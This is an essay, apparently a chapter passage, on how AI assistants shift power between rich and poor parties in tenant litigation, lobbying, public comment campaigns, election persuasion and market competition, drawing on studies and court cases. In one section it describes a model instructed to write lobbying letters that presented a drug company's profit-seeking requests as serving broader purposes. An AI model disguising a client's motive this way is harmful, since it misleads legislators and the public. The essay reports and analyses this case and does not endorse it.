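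Suppose the tenant will otherwise recover $2,400, and the company can file a motion that costs $500 to prepare and has a 10% chance of ending the case. Against a tenant who can afford to reply, the motion saves the company an expected $240, which is less than it costs. But a lawyer's reply would cost this tenant $800, and there is a 25% chance that the tenant gives up instead. The motion now saves an expected $600 from the chance that the tenant gives up and $180 from the chance that the tenant replies and loses. After costs, the company gains an expected $280, entirely because the tenant is short of money.

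AI makes this test less useful. If an assistant cuts the cost of the motion to $50, the company would file it against anyone, because $240 is more than $50. The motion would no longer count as attrition under the test, but the tenant would still face an $800 bill. Cheap drafting makes it worthwhile to file weak arguments that nobody would have paid for before, so the burden on the other side can grow without anyone intending it. If the tenant's assistant writes a sound reply for almost nothing, the burden shrinks again.

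Poorer parties can wear down richer ones too. Law & Inequality's *The Surge of Pro Se Plaintiffs* describes, from inside a Minneapolis defence firm, longer complaints and more motions that looked professional but were legally unsound. Someone who drafts for free can run up the legal fees of a company that pays by the hour, and may sincerely believe every word they file. An assistant that always helped the weaker side file more would sometimes help it run up those fees with unsound filings.

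### What courts can see

Courts can stop a rich party from wearing down a poorer one with costly demands better than an AI assistant can, because they also hear from the party who has to meet those demands. If a company demands five years of a tenant's bank statements, the company's assistant knows only the company's reason for asking. A judge can ask the tenant what it would cost to find the statements and the company what it expects to learn from them, then narrow the demand or make the company pay that cost.

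American federal judges can openly weigh the imbalance when deciding what evidence the parties must exchange. They must consider each side's resources and access to information, along with the importance of the issues and the amount in dispute. Another rule forbids filings meant to harass, delay or needlessly increase costs, and lets judges punish violations. The parties can contest these decisions and sometimes appeal. A user whose assistant quietly made the same judgment would have no similar way to challenge it.

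Courts usually act only when somebody asks. A tenant who doesn't know that a judge can limit a demand for documents may simply try to comply, or give up, and an assistant can easily explain that option. Remedies also come late. McDonald's sued Steel and Morris in 1990, and the European Court of Human Rights ruled 15 years later. Judges usually see one case at a time, so they may never notice that a tactic they would tolerate in a single case is oppressive when it is used in 2,000.

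Courts also have limited time. Shah and Levy estimate that cases without lawyers generated 158% more early docket entries per court by mid-2025 than before AI, and only Congress can add federal judges. Courts can use AI themselves. In early results from a Los Angeles project to check the documents behind debt claims, reviewers with AI support made 53% fewer errors and took 33% less time, according to Pew's *Debt Collection Lawsuits Continue to Flood State and Local Courts* (2026). Checks like these protect defendants who never respond to the lawsuit, and who therefore wouldn't be helped by an AI assistant of their own.

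Even the best-run court can't correct the outcome of a dispute that never reaches it. Galanter suggests that the most successful repeat players may be those whose opponents give up. The company's first letter, which an assistant may have written, can end the dispute if the tenant believes it and drops the claim.

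## Lobbying and public consultation

A court can enforce New York's 14-day deadline for returning deposits, but the legislature that set the deadline in 2019 can change it. If the property company persuaded the legislature to give landlords 60 days instead, it would gain an advantage in every later dispute, including those that tenants never take to court.

### What lobbyists supply

Lobbyists spend most of their time on legislators who already agree with them. That would be a strange way to buy votes or change minds, which is what people often imagine lobbyists do. Campaign contributions don't look much like the price of a vote either. One careful study found that farm groups gave only $180 extra in return for a vote on a 1985 farm bill.

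*Lobbying as Legislative Subsidy* (Hall and Deardorff, 2006) explains the pattern by treating lobbying as a subsidy. Legislators care about more issues than their staff have time for. Lobbyists specialise in a few issues and give like-minded legislators policy information, political intelligence (such as which colleagues are wavering) and labour (such as drafting speeches and amendments). This help lets legislators do more on those issues without changing their opinions.

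Suppose a state senator's office has 100 staff hours a week and spends 10 of them on housing. If a housing lobbyist does 20 hours of the office's work and the senator's priorities stay the same, housing gets only 2 of the freed hours and other issues get 18. A senator who already spends 60% of staff time on housing would give it 12 of the 20, so lobbyists gain the most by helping their strongest allies.

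Hall and Deardorff think that lobbying usually works more like a matching grant, because the office has to contribute some effort too. Suppose the lobbyist adds an hour for every hour that the first senator's staff spend on housing, and the office responds by moving 5 hours to housing from other issues. Housing now gets 30 hours of work, including the lobbyist's 15, while everything else falls from 90 hours to 85. Hall and Deardorff write that representation is "compromised without individual representatives being compromised." In this example, people who care about schools have lost some of their senator's attention, although nobody has bribed or misled the senator.

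Lawrence Lessig, a law professor who campaigns against the influence of money in politics, draws a similar conclusion, according to Marginal Revolution's *A model of political corruption* (2011). Legislators get this help mostly from groups with money, so they spend more time on the parts of their agenda that those groups share.

The theory allows for some persuasion. Hall and Deardorff expect lobbyists to try to change a legislator's mind when the legislator has no strong view, a public vote is likely and the result is in doubt. They also expect legislators to listen to groups with no money for campaigns if the groups' research is useful, but most such groups can produce far less research than business can.

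### What an assistant makes cheap

An AI assistant can do much of the research and drafting that lobbying requires. In an afternoon, a tenants' union with one paid organiser can use it to compare deposit laws in other states, estimate what a 60-day deadline would cost tenants and draft an amendment. The opposing company could already pay people to do this work, so the union probably gains more. The senator's staff can also use an assistant, which makes them less dependent on either side's research.

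Political intelligence is harder for an assistant to supply because much of it comes from private conversations. An assistant also can't give the union the company's internal figures on how long inspections take, or a lobbyist's ten years of acquaintance with the senator's chief of staff. Hall and Deardorff note that legislators' offices often call friendly lobbyists themselves, and that a contribution may help a group get its own calls returned. If every group can send a polished amendment, staff will probably start with the ones from people they know, so easier drafting could make personal access more valuable.

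*Large Language Models as Corporate Lobbyists* (Nay, 2023), an early test of AI lobbying that was limited to paperwork, evaluated how well a model could judge whether bills in Congress were relevant to particular companies. The model, which OpenAI released in the same week as ChatGPT, was right in 75.1% of 485 cases. That was only about 20 more cases than it would have got right by answering "no" every time, which would have scored 70.9%. Its immediate predecessor scored 52.2%. Current models are far more capable, so these figures are mainly of historical interest.

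The model's letters to the bills' sponsors are still relevant because they show how lobbying can hide a motive. In its first letter for Alkermes, a drug company, the model supported a bill that would make drug companies negotiate prices with Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans. Nay then instructed the model to seek changes that would increase the company's profits, but to present them as serving broader purposes. In the second letter, the model asked the negotiators to consider research costs, in the interest of "fair and reasonable" prices. A legislator can guess the motive if this letter comes from a drug company's lawyer, but it would be much more misleading if it came from a patients' group that the company had secretly set up.

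### Does money win?

Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page (2014) compared 1,779 proposed changes to US policy with opinion polls and the positions of major interest groups. They found that affluent citizens and organised groups, especially business groups, had substantial influence, while the average citizen's preferences made almost no difference once the study controlled for the views of the other two. The government adopted about 18% of changes when a fifth of affluent Americans supported them, and about 45% when four-fifths did.

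Omar Bashir (2015) objected that the method could not reliably separate the influence of average and affluent citizens because their opinions are so similar. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien (2017) found that the middle class and the rich agreed on about 90% of the proposals. On the 185 where they disagreed, the rich got the outcome they wanted 53% of the time, a margin small enough to be due to chance. This weakens the claim that the rich usually defeat everyone else, although people who get what they want only because the rich want it too have little power of their own.

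*Lobbying and Policy Change* (2009), by Frank Baumgartner and colleagues, followed 98 issues in Washington. About 60% of the campaigns failed to change policy, and differences in resources explained less than 5% of the difference between success and failure. Rich and poor groups often worked on the same side, and defenders of existing policy had a large advantage.

These results do not show that money is harmless. Existing policy includes whatever earlier lobbying achieved, so an advantage for the status quo can protect policies that money helped to win. The researchers also found their issues by asking lobbyists what they were working on, so they missed problems that nobody had the resources to raise.

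The evidence gives an assistant a reason not to treat every letter from a rich lobby as a serious threat to the balance of power. It is less useful for judging a system that tracks every housing bill in 50 states and sends each sympathetic legislator a finished amendment, because nobody could buy one when these researchers collected their data.

### Letters and comments

Officials have long treated letters from the public as a sign of how much people care, partly because a letter takes effort to write. In 2020, Sarah Kreps and Douglas Kriner of Cornell University tested whether AI-written letters would get the same attention. They report in Brookings' *How generative AI impacts democratic engagement* that students wrote letters from the left and the right on six issues, and GPT-3, then OpenAI's best model, used these as examples to write more. The researchers sent 32,398 emails to about 7,200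 state legislators.

In a study Kreps and Kriner published in 2023, legislators answered the AI letters only about two percentage points less often than the human ones. The gap was almost zero on gun control and health, and about four points on policing, reproductive rights and taxes. A reply shows that an office found a letter worth answering. It doesn't show that the letter changed a vote. But the model was much weaker than today's, and in one letter it had a "Rebecca Johnson" describe herself as a single father.

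People were inventing supporters on a large scale before AI assistants could help them do it. In 2017 the Federal Communications Commission received 21.7 million comments on net neutrality, the principle that internet providers should treat all traffic equally, and only 6% were unique. A campaign against net neutrality produced more than 8 million of the comments. One college student who supported net neutrality used a script to submit another 7 million.

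Until September 2026, regulations.gov, the main US government website for public comments, made this even easier. Anyone who attached a file could claim that it represented up to 999,999 people, and the site added that number to the public total. Marcum and Haddad (2026), in *GSA Closed the Comment Count Loophole on Regulations.gov*, report that their test raised one total from 310 to over a million. Reporters had cited 500,000 comments on a proposed change to federal grants when the true number was about 164,000.

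Genuine totals have risen too. *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (Marcum and Paine, 2026) found that the site published an average of 279,000 comments a year on proposed rules from 2008 to 2015 and 1.52 million a year from 2016 to 2025. A few proposals attracted very large campaigns. Most of the second period came before ChatGPT, so AI can't be the whole explanation. But according to Political Wire's *AI-Powered Emails Invade Public Comments Process* (2026), Bloomberg was reporting by June 2026 that campaigns about energy projects and environmental rules often used AI, and that some agencies were considering ways to screen it out.

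The most disputed recent case is from Southern California, where the regional air-quality board voted 7–5 in June 2025 against rules that would have added fees to gas heaters and encouraged electric ones. Staff had estimated that the rules would prevent nearly 2,500 early deaths. Before the vote, the agency received more than 20,000 opposing comments through CiviClick, a company that advertises an AI-powered platform for advocacy campaigns. Government Technology's *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, a reprint of a *Los Angeles Times* investigation, reports that agency insiders thought the comments had almost certainly influenced the board.

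It is unclear how many of the comments were false, or whether AI wrote any of them. Staff contacted 172 of the supposed senders, but only five replied. Takemura's *Did fake comments sink SoCal clean heat rules?* reports that two confirmed their letters and three knew nothing about them. CiviClick's chief executive denies using AI in this campaign. He also says the company contacted more than half a million people, in which case about one in 25 would have had to agree to send a message.

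The effect on the vote is just as uncertain. Almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and a federal prosecutor had threatened to sue. Matt Klink, the consultant who ran the campaign, said it made a "massive difference", but he had a commercial interest in saying so. He did not tell the *Los Angeles Times* who had paid for the campaign.

### Real and invented supporters

An assistant can help a small group without making it look larger. Marcum and Paine point out that US law does not require federal agencies to consider how many comments they receive, and focuses instead on the substance of the arguments. Twelve tenants may therefore achieve more by submitting one comment with dates, receipts and a clear explanation of how a 60-day wait would affect them than by submitting 10,000 copies of a poor one. Elected officials are more likely to consider how many people are affected, but the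 tenants can truthfully say that there are twelve of them.

The assistant should refuse if the tenants' union asks for letters from 4,000 people who don't exist, or if the company asks for letters from 4,000 imaginary small landlords. Either set of letters would mislead the official about what the public wants, so the assistant doesn't need to work out which side is weaker. The same reasoning applies to the student who submitted 7 million fake comments, even though the student was poorer than the telecoms industry.

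A campaign can also mislead officials when its supporters are real. Suppose 4,000 landlords agree to send a company's letter, and the company asks an AI assistant for 4,000 different versions so that each looks like the sender's own work. Every name is genuine, but the variation hides that one organisation wrote all the letters. Sending an ordinary form letter is more honest, because officials can recognise it as one. If the assistant instead asks each landlord what happened to them and writes that down, the differences between the letters are real.

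Honest help can still put pressure on officials and other people. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1159* (2026), an analysis of a California bill, describes Objector, a British service that finds grounds for opposing a planning application and writes the objection in minutes. A couple in Kent designed it after spending, by their estimate, hundreds of hours opposing the conversion of a nearby building into a mosque. Two residents look like the weaker side when they oppose a large developer, but they may not when they oppose a congregation seeking somewhere to pray.

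California enacted SB 1159 in September 2026. The text, in GovBuddy's *SB 1159* (2026), lets people use AI to take part in government at a volume "reasonably consistent with ordinary participation" and forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a person took part. That is close to the right distinction, but the ban applies only when someone uses AI. If CiviClick's denial is true, the ban would not cover a repeat of the same campaign, even if some of the letters were forged.

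An older California law avoids this problem by forbidding lobbyists, whatever technology they use, to create a false appearance of public support or to write to officials in someone's name without that person's consent. In July 2026 the governor also signed AB 1736, a bill on lobbyists' employers and "fictitious appearances" (Office of the Governor of California, *Governor Newsom signs legislation 7.13.2026*, 2026).

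SB 1159 also lets agencies use tools to check for AI. According to the Assembly committee, the tools that California requires developers to provide detect AI-generated images, audio and video, so they are little help with written letters. Even a perfect detector would not show whether the sender was real. It would flag a letter from a tenant who used AI for help with English, but not letters that a consultant forged by hand. Two civil-liberties groups opposed the bill partly because officials might dismiss unwelcome comments as AI-generated. Contacting a sample of senders is a more direct check, although it can reveal little when few people answer, as with the five replies in Southern California.

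### Who has to disclose lobbying?

Disclosure laws let the public see who is trying to influence officials and roughly how much they spend. The main US federal law is the Lobbying Disclosure Act of 1995. The EU uses a Transparency Register, whose current rules come from a 2021 agreement between the European Parliament, the Council and the Commission.

| | United States | European Union |
|---|---|---|
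| Who registers | Firms and organisations with paid lobbyists, above certain spending levels. A lobbyist makes more than one contact and spends at least 20% of their time for that client on lobbying | Those who try to influence EU policy, with some exemptions but no minimum share of time |
| Research and drafting | Counts if it supports contacts with officials | Counts, including position papers and draft amendments |
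| Public comments and letter campaigns | Mostly outside the law | Included |
| Spending reports | Quarterly, rounded to the nearest $10,000 | Yearly, in bands, for commercial interests |
| Enforcement | Civil fines and, for corrupt violations, prison | Removal from the register, which can block meetings with senior officials |

Neither the Act nor the agreement mentions AI. Both still cover an AI-drafted letter that a registered lobbyist sends to an official, because the lobbyist is responsible for it. But the US law measures lobbying partly by human time. Suppose an employee of the property company works 500 hours in a quarter and spends 120 of them lobbying Congress. That is 24%, so the employee counts as a lobbyist. If an AI assistant cuts the lobbying work to 80 hours, the share falls to 16% and the employee no longer counts, even if the letters and meetings are the same. If nobody else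 at the company qualifies, it may not have to register.

The EU has no such time limit, but using an assistant would still reduce a company's reported spending, so the same reported amount could represent much more lobbying. Nay asked in 2023 how lobbying disclosure laws should change once AI does more of the work. In April, the Senate Privacy, Digital Technologies, and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 1159* (2026) analysed a version of the California bill that covered the state's main lobbying law. The final version does not cover that law, so it does not resolve Nay's question for California.

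US lobbying rules exempt public comments and letter campaigns, so a company can pay for thousands of letters from invented supporters without reporting them as lobbying. An assistant helping with a letter campaign can suggest naming the sponsor in every letter, whether the sponsor is a landlords' association or a tenants' union.

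## Election campaigns and political persuasion

If a legislature gives landlords 60 days to return deposits, a tenants' union can campaign against the senators who voted for the change, and a landlords' association can spend more than the union to defend them. Courts have disagreed for fifty years about whether the law may stop richer groups from having more influence over elections.

### The American refusal to equalise

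In 1974 the US Congress limited donations to federal candidates and spending by candidates and their supporters. In *Buckley v. Valeo* (1976), the Supreme Court upheld the donation limits, because a large donation can buy a favour, but struck down the spending limits. Defenders of the law had argued that it would equalise people's ability to influence elections. The court replied that restricting some people's speech to strengthen the relative voice of others was "wholly foreign to the First Amendment", which protects free speech.

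The court also doubted that equal spending would give candidates equal opportunities, since it might handicap a candidate whom voters did not already know. For example, in the contest formula with r = 1, suppose a senator's existing fame counts as 6 units of effort and a challenger's as 1. If the senator's campaign adds 6 units and the better-funded challenger's adds 12, the senator has a 12/25 = 48% chance of winning. Capping each campaign at 6 units raises that chance to 12/19 = 63%. A cap would instead help a poor challenger against a rich senator, so its effect depends on which candidate has more money.

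In 1990 the court made an exception for companies, letting Michigan ban them from spending their own funds to support candidates so that wealth from business would not distort politics. It overruled that decision in *Citizens United v. FEC* (2010), which lets companies spend as much as they like on elections if they act independently of the candidates. The majority reasoned that all speakers, including newspapers, pay for their speech with money from the economic marketplace. If Congress could silence a company because its wealth did not reflect public support for its views, they argued, it could silence a newspaper too.

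Arizona tried to help poorer candidates without capping what richer ones could spend. Candidates who accepted certain restrictions received public money, $21,479 for a contested state House race in 2010. Once a privately funded opponent raised more than that, the publicly funded candidate received 94 cents for each additional dollar the opponent raised, until the total public funding reached three times the original grant. If the opponent raised $30,000, the publicly funded candidate would receive about $29,500 in total.

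The Supreme Court struck down Arizona's matching-funds provision by 5–4 in *Arizona Free Enterprise Club's Freedom Club PAC v. Bennett* (2011), because a candidate who spent more on speech could automatically trigger public funding for a rival. The majority objected to that link, not to the amount of public money. Chief Justice John Roberts called levelling electoral opportunities "a dangerous enterprise", since it means deciding which strengths may affect the result. Justice Elena Kagan argued in dissent that the law restricted nobody's speech, and that candidates would not join a public scheme that left them unable to compete.

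The court rejected equalisation again in June 2026, when it voted 6–3 in *National Republican Senatorial Committee v. Federal Election Commission* to strike down limits on what parties could spend in coordination with their own candidates. For a Senate candidate, the limits had ranged from $130,600 to about $4.1 million, depending on the state. Justice Brett Kavanaugh wrote that Congress may not restrict campaign spending to level the playing field, although nobody had defended these limits on that ground. The dispute was over whether donors could use parties to get around the limits on gifts to candidates. Kagan warned that a donor could now give a party up to half a million dollars to cover a candidate's bills, compared with $7,000 directly, according to the ABA Journal. The court now accepts limits on campaign money only to prevent people from exchanging it for official favours, or appearing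 to.

### The case for limits

The Supreme Court of Canada reached the opposite conclusion in *Harper v. Canada* (2004). Stephen Harper, later prime minister, had challenged limits on election advertising by groups other than parties and candidates. As the Centre for Constitutional Studies' *Harper v Canada (2004)* explains, the court upheld the limits because the richest citizens could otherwise monopolise election debate and deny their opponents a reasonable opportunity to speak.

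Limits can also protect the people who write them, as when Ontario's governing party restricted its critics more than itself. Ontario allowed outside groups to spend $600,000 on political advertising in the 12 months before the official election period. Political parties could spend any amount in the first six of those months and $1 million in the last six, according to Law360's *Split SCC strikes down 3rd-party political ad spending limits*. In 2025 the Supreme Court of Canada struck down the limits on outside groups by 5–4. Mondaq's *Supreme Court of Canada strikes down Ontario's third party ad spending limits* reports that the majority still supported the egalitarian approach but objected that parties could drown out everyone else.

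The United Kingdom bans all paid political advertising on television and radio. In *Animal Defenders International v. United Kingdom* (2013), a campaign group that wanted to broadcast an advert about the treatment of primates challenged the ban. The European Court of Human Rights upheld it by nine votes to eight. The court accepted that the ban could stop wealthy groups from dominating the most influential media, and noted that the campaigners could still use newspapers and the internet. The campaigners were not wealthy themselves, but the court accepted that deciding case by case which advertisers were too powerful could lead to uncertainty, litigation and arbitrary decisions. A general rule was therefore defensible even if it sometimes blocked a harmless advert.

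### Do these arguments apply to a private company?

The strongest argument against equalising candidates' advantages is that somebody has to choose which ones to equalise. Candidates differ in money, fame, volunteers and eloquence. A rule that offsets money but ignores fame helps famous candidates, and the people who write election rules usually have a stake in the result. The strongest argument for spending limits is that voters can't make an informed choice if one side has bought most of the opportunities to reach them, so limiting that side's spending can protect voters' freedom to hear the other side.

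The First Amendment restrains governments, so an AI company does not violate it by refusing to write a speech. But the argument about who chooses applies to the company at least as strongly. Voters can remove a legislature, and courts can strike down its rules, as happened in Ontario. Voters and courts cannot easily correct a developer that gives some candidates weaker help, and those candidates may never find out.

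The argument for spending limits applies less well to AI assistants. A spending limit binds every candidate, but a developer can withdraw only its own product, and a rich candidate can still hire a consultant. The argument is also strongest where space or attention is scarce, as it was on television. An assistant that drafts one candidate's leaflet does not stop anyone from reading another's. A system that messages every voter in the district every day is closer to the television case, because voters will read only so many messages.

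An assistant that gives every candidate the same quality of help resembles a fixed public grant, which the US Supreme Court allows. One that writes better speeches for candidates with less money resembles Arizona's matching funds, which the Court struck down. But Arizona published its formula, so candidates knew what their rivals would receive.

### How well does AI persuade?

Two large studies appeared in December 2025. In one, *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues* (*Nature*), Hause Lin and colleagues had voters in three countries talk to chatbots that argued for a candidate. Before the 2024 US election, a chatbot supporting Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale, and one supporting Donald Trump moved likely Harris voters 1.5 points towards him. The effects in Canada and Poland were larger, at around 10 points. In all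 three countries, the chatbots that argued for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational artificial intelligence*, published in *Science*, tested 19 models on nearly 77,000 people in Britain. Training a model specifically to persuade made it up to 51% more persuasive, and changing its instructions made it up to 27% more persuasive. With this training, a small model that anyone could download became about as persuasive as GPT-4o, then one of OpenAI's leading models. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate. A campaign that the leading developers refuse to help may therefore still find a persuasive model elsewhere, possibly a less accurate one.

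Neither study compared AI with expert human persuaders. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that did, with 6,923 participants. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, had a text conversation with a person or an AI model, and rated it again. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes, and the researchers did not tell participants which they were talking to. The results below are in points on that scale, relative to a chat about a non-political topic.

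| Human persuaders | Preparation | Shift they produced | AI's lead over them |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 members of the public | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 top performers from a tournament of 1,154 people | About three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| 56 elite debaters, including four world champions | About eight hours of paid research, plus practice | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| 19 professional canvassers | The issues a week in advance | 6.9 | 5.9 |

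The best human debaters and canvassers could win up to £1,000, and the debaters had chosen the issues. Forty-three of the debaters then spent about eight hours studying the AI that had beaten them, including what it would have written at any point in their own conversations. The AI's lead over the debaters, measured within each experiment, fell from 6.0 points to 4.1, but the debaters' own improvement could have been due to chance.

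The AI seems to have won by supplying more information. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' length and speed, its lead disappeared, and the number of checkable claims it made fell from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across the groups of humans and AI models, those that made more claims were more persuasive.

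Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and participants were barely more likely to think their partner had made things up when more of the claims were wrong. If a tenth of the AI's 37 claims per conversation were false, a campaign that held 100,000 such conversations would spread about 370,000 false claims. An assistant that refuses to lie for anyone must therefore also check its facts, because voters are unlikely to catch its mistakes.

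The fourth experiment measured donations. Participants talked to an AI model or to canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for Save the Children, and could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. The AI raised the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for the canvassers.

### What remained, and what campaigns can use

In September 2026 the researchers contacted the participants again. Among the 2,782 who answered about policy, typically ten months after their conversations, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later.

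A single conversation is therefore unlikely to produce a large, lasting shift in opinion. This is less reassuring for elections, because a campaign can talk to voters in the final week and needs the effect to last only until they vote. The effect of repeated conversations is unknown.

Getting voters to have a conversation may be harder than persuading them. The researchers paid people to spend several minutes in a conversation that most voters would ignore. If a campaign texts 200,000 people and 1% have a full conversation, it reaches 2,000. Even if one in twenty of those changes their vote, that is only 100 people, which could decide a close race for a state legislature but not many others. The human persuaders were also strangers to the participants, so a friend or a trusted local figure might have done better.

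Hackenburg and colleagues report that some political campaigns and covert influence operations now use AI for two-way text conversations. They cite, among other evidence, a July 2026 NPR article about political text messages and a 2026 case study by a company called Convos of a Wisconsin Supreme Court election. This is evidence that campaigns use the technology, but a company's case study of its own work is weak evidence that it wins votes. Telling voters that they are talking to AI may not weaken its effect much, since research on labelled messages has not found that labels make them less persuasive.

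### Influence for the supplier

Persuasive AI could strengthen those who are already powerful if they can buy better systems or reach more people. It could also help small campaigns that can't afford many canvassers. The researchers paid their canvassers £140 an hour, or about £23 for a ten-minute conversation. But Hackenburg and colleagues also warn that even if every campaign had the same access, influence could pass to the companies that supply the AI.

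Suppose two candidates each put in 10 units of effort and use the same assistant. It doubles the effect of one campaign's work but multiplies the other's by only 1.6, perhaps because the developer has made the model reluctant to argue for some of that candidate's policies. Their efforts are now worth 20 and 16 units, and the first candidate's chance of winning rises from 50% to 56%. Each campaign does better using the assistant than not using it, so neither has an obvious reason to complain, and neither sees what the assistant writes for the other.

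A developer could unintentionally help one campaign more than another. In the American experiment by Lin and colleagues, the pro-Harris chatbot moved opposing voters more than twice as far as the pro-Trump chatbot. That doesn't prove the model was biased, because one group of voters may have been more open to persuasion. Even so, a developer that wants to treat campaigns equally has to compare the help each side receives, as well as check that its assistant accepts both sides' requests.

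The developer may also care who wins, for instance if one candidate promises to regulate AI. Competition between developers offers some protection, because a campaign that notices it is getting poor help can switch to another model. This protection is weaker if the leading models share a bias, or if voters absorb that bias directly when they ask a chatbot about politics.

### Three policies towards campaigns

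A developer could help every campaign equally, favour challengers, or refuse to help any campaign. We can compare these policies in a race between the senator from the earlier example, who has 6 units of fame and 6 of campaign work, and a poorer challenger, who has 1 unit of fame and 3 of campaign work. The assistant doubles the campaign work of anyone it helps but does not change their fame. If it refuses to help the senator, the senator can pay for a substitute that multiplies campaign work by 1.8, which the challenger cannot afford.

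| Policy | Senator's effort | Challenger's effort | Senator's chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody has AI | 12 | 4 | 75% |
| Serve both alike | 18 | 7 | 72% |
| Help only the challenger, and the senator has no substitute | 12 | 7 | 63% |
| Help only the challenger, and the senator buys a substitute | 16.8 | 7 | 71% |
| Refuse both, and the senator buys a substitute | 16.8 | 4 | 81% |

Serving both alike helps the challenger slightly in this example, because more of the challenger's strength comes from campaigning and less from fame. But if the senator's larger staff used the assistant better, and tripled the senator's campaign work while the challenger's only doubled, the senator's chance would rise to 77%. The assistant can serve campaigns alike and still write them different speeches, but it should give each candidate equally good arguments for their own position and refuse equally to invent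 facts.

If the senator can buy a substitute for the assistant, favouring challengers lowers the senator's chance of winning by only about one percentage point compared with serving both candidates alike. The policy looks more attractive if the senator has no substitute, but it requires the developer to take sides. If one party holds 60 of a legislature's 100 seats and every member runs again, favouring challengers means working against that party in 60 races and for it in 40. Some challengers are also stronger than the incumbents they face, so the policy would give extra help to a billionaire running for the first time against a little-known councillor.

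Refusing to help any candidate treats them all identically but benefits the senator most, who is already known and can pay for help elsewhere. It would also be hard to enforce, since a candidate can ask for a speech about housing without mentioning the election. Refusal does keep the developer from influencing elections through the help it gives campaigns, and it means the assistant doesn't have to decide who is weaker. Britain's ban on political adverts on TV and radio has similar advantages, but it covers every broadcaster, and the UK gives the larger parties free airtime. A developer that refuses alone gives challengers nothing comparable in place of the help it withholds.

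Serving all campaigns alike is therefore the best default of the three, although developers' published rules on political content may restrict particular uses. An assistant might, for example, help every campaign with speeches, research and leaflets, but refuse to run automated private conversations with voters for any of them. In those conversations, a bias or false claim in the model could affect the most people with the least chance that a rival or a journalist would see it. Even this narrower refusal would favour rich campaigns, which could still pay canvassers, over poor ones, which would lose their cheapest way of talking to voters one at a time.

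## Competition between companies

If the property company cuts its rents by $100 a month, a smaller landlord on the same street may lose tenants and eventually have to sell. The company knows this could happen and may even hope for it. Most people would still not think the company did anything wrong, because tenants on that street now pay less.

### Why companies may harm their rivals

Each seller gains by undercutting the others, but when they all do it, they all earn less. Joseph Heath, in *An Adversarial Ethic for Business* (2007), points out that much of ordinary morality exists to get people out of such situations. A rule against leaving newspapers on the subway, for example, makes every rider better off. In markets, society deliberately keeps sellers in this situation, and antitrust law forbids them to escape it by agreeing not to compete. Buyers get lower prices, and everyone can see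 from those prices which goods are scarce.

Heath argues that the benefits of competition justify only the methods of winning that produce them. He compares two ways for an athlete to beat a rival, training harder and taking steroids. Both put pressure on other athletes to do the same, but training produces better sport, while steroids ruin people's health. Competition can also push companies into harmful methods. In Hungary in 1994, paprika makers improved the colour of their product by adding ground-up old paint, much of it containing lead. The practice became so common that officials had to remove all paprika from the country's shops.

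Heath's central rule is that firms should not exploit market failures, conditions that let a firm profit without serving the public. The main ones are costs that fall on outsiders (such as pollution), facts that only one side knows, and market power. Heath allows "hardball", including tough bargaining and aggressive pricing, but rejects "sharp practices" such as deception and creative accounting, even when they are legal. One of his examples is the label "now fat free" on a food that never contained fat.

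An assistant can often apply this rule without knowing which firm is stronger. For example, it can help any landlord, large or small, cut repair costs and lower the rent, and decline to help any landlord hide a damp problem from new tenants.

A serious objection is that the rule may not improve real markets, which have many failures at once. Economists have shown that when one failure remains, removing another can make matters worse. Suppose a paint factory has a monopoly and pollutes a river. Because its price is high, it sells less paint and pollutes less. If it gives up its market power but keeps polluting, buyers gain but pollution rises, and the overall effect could be good or bad. Heath acknowledges this problem, and that competition would probably stop any company from following all his rules in the near term. Jeffrey Moriarty, a philosopher at Bentley University, concludes that the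 theory doesn't establish what real businesspeople ought to do, although he suggests two ways to modify it.

The objection is strongest against the claim that following the rule always makes markets more efficient. It does little to excuse the paprika makers, whose conduct is wrong by ordinary moral standards anyway. But Heath's theory also leaves out rights and fairness. He bases his rules on efficiency instead, according to the review of *Morality, Competition, and the Firm* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews. A chain that uses better goods and lower prices to drive every family shop out of a town breaks none of these rules.

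### When a strong firm must hold back

Competition law, unlike the professional rules for lawyers, treats stronger parties differently. The European Commission (1981) fined Michelin's Dutch subsidiary 680,000 ECU, a forerunner of the euro, over its discounts to tyre dealers. Michelin set each dealer an annual sales target without publishing its discount scale, so a dealer who bought from a rival late in the year risked losing a discount on the whole year's purchases. The European Court of Justice reduced the fine in 1983 but upheld the main finding. It held that being dominant is not an offence, but that a dominant firm has a "special responsibility" not to let its conduct impair genuine competition.

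Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the application of Article 102* (2026), a dominant firm may have to avoid practices that its smaller rivals can use freely. A firm is normally dominant if it has held at least half of a market for a sustained period, and generally is not if it has less than 40%. The law does not protect smaller rivals from a better competitor, however. For pricing, the Commission usually asks whether the conduct could exclude a hypothetical competitor that is as efficient as the dominant firm but lacks its market position.

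The same loyalty rebate can be harmless when one firm offers it but not when another does. Suppose the property company needs 1,000 tins of paint a year, and every maker charges $20 a tin and spends $14 producing it. One maker offers 10% off every tin, a total of $2,000, if the company buys all 1,000 from it.

If the maker is small, the company can easily do without it, so a rival can compete for the whole order. If the maker is dominant, the company may need 800 of its tins anyway, perhaps to match walls it has already painted. A rival can then compete for only the other 200 tins, but the company loses the full $2,000 rebate if it buys those from the rival.

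| | Small maker | Dominant maker |
|---|---|---|
| Tins the company could buy from a rival | 1,000 | 200 |
| Rebate it would lose | $2,000 | $2,000 |
| Lost rebate per tin | $2 | $10 |
| Price the rival must match | $18 | $10 |
| Rival's profit per tin, at a cost of $14 | $4 | −$4 |

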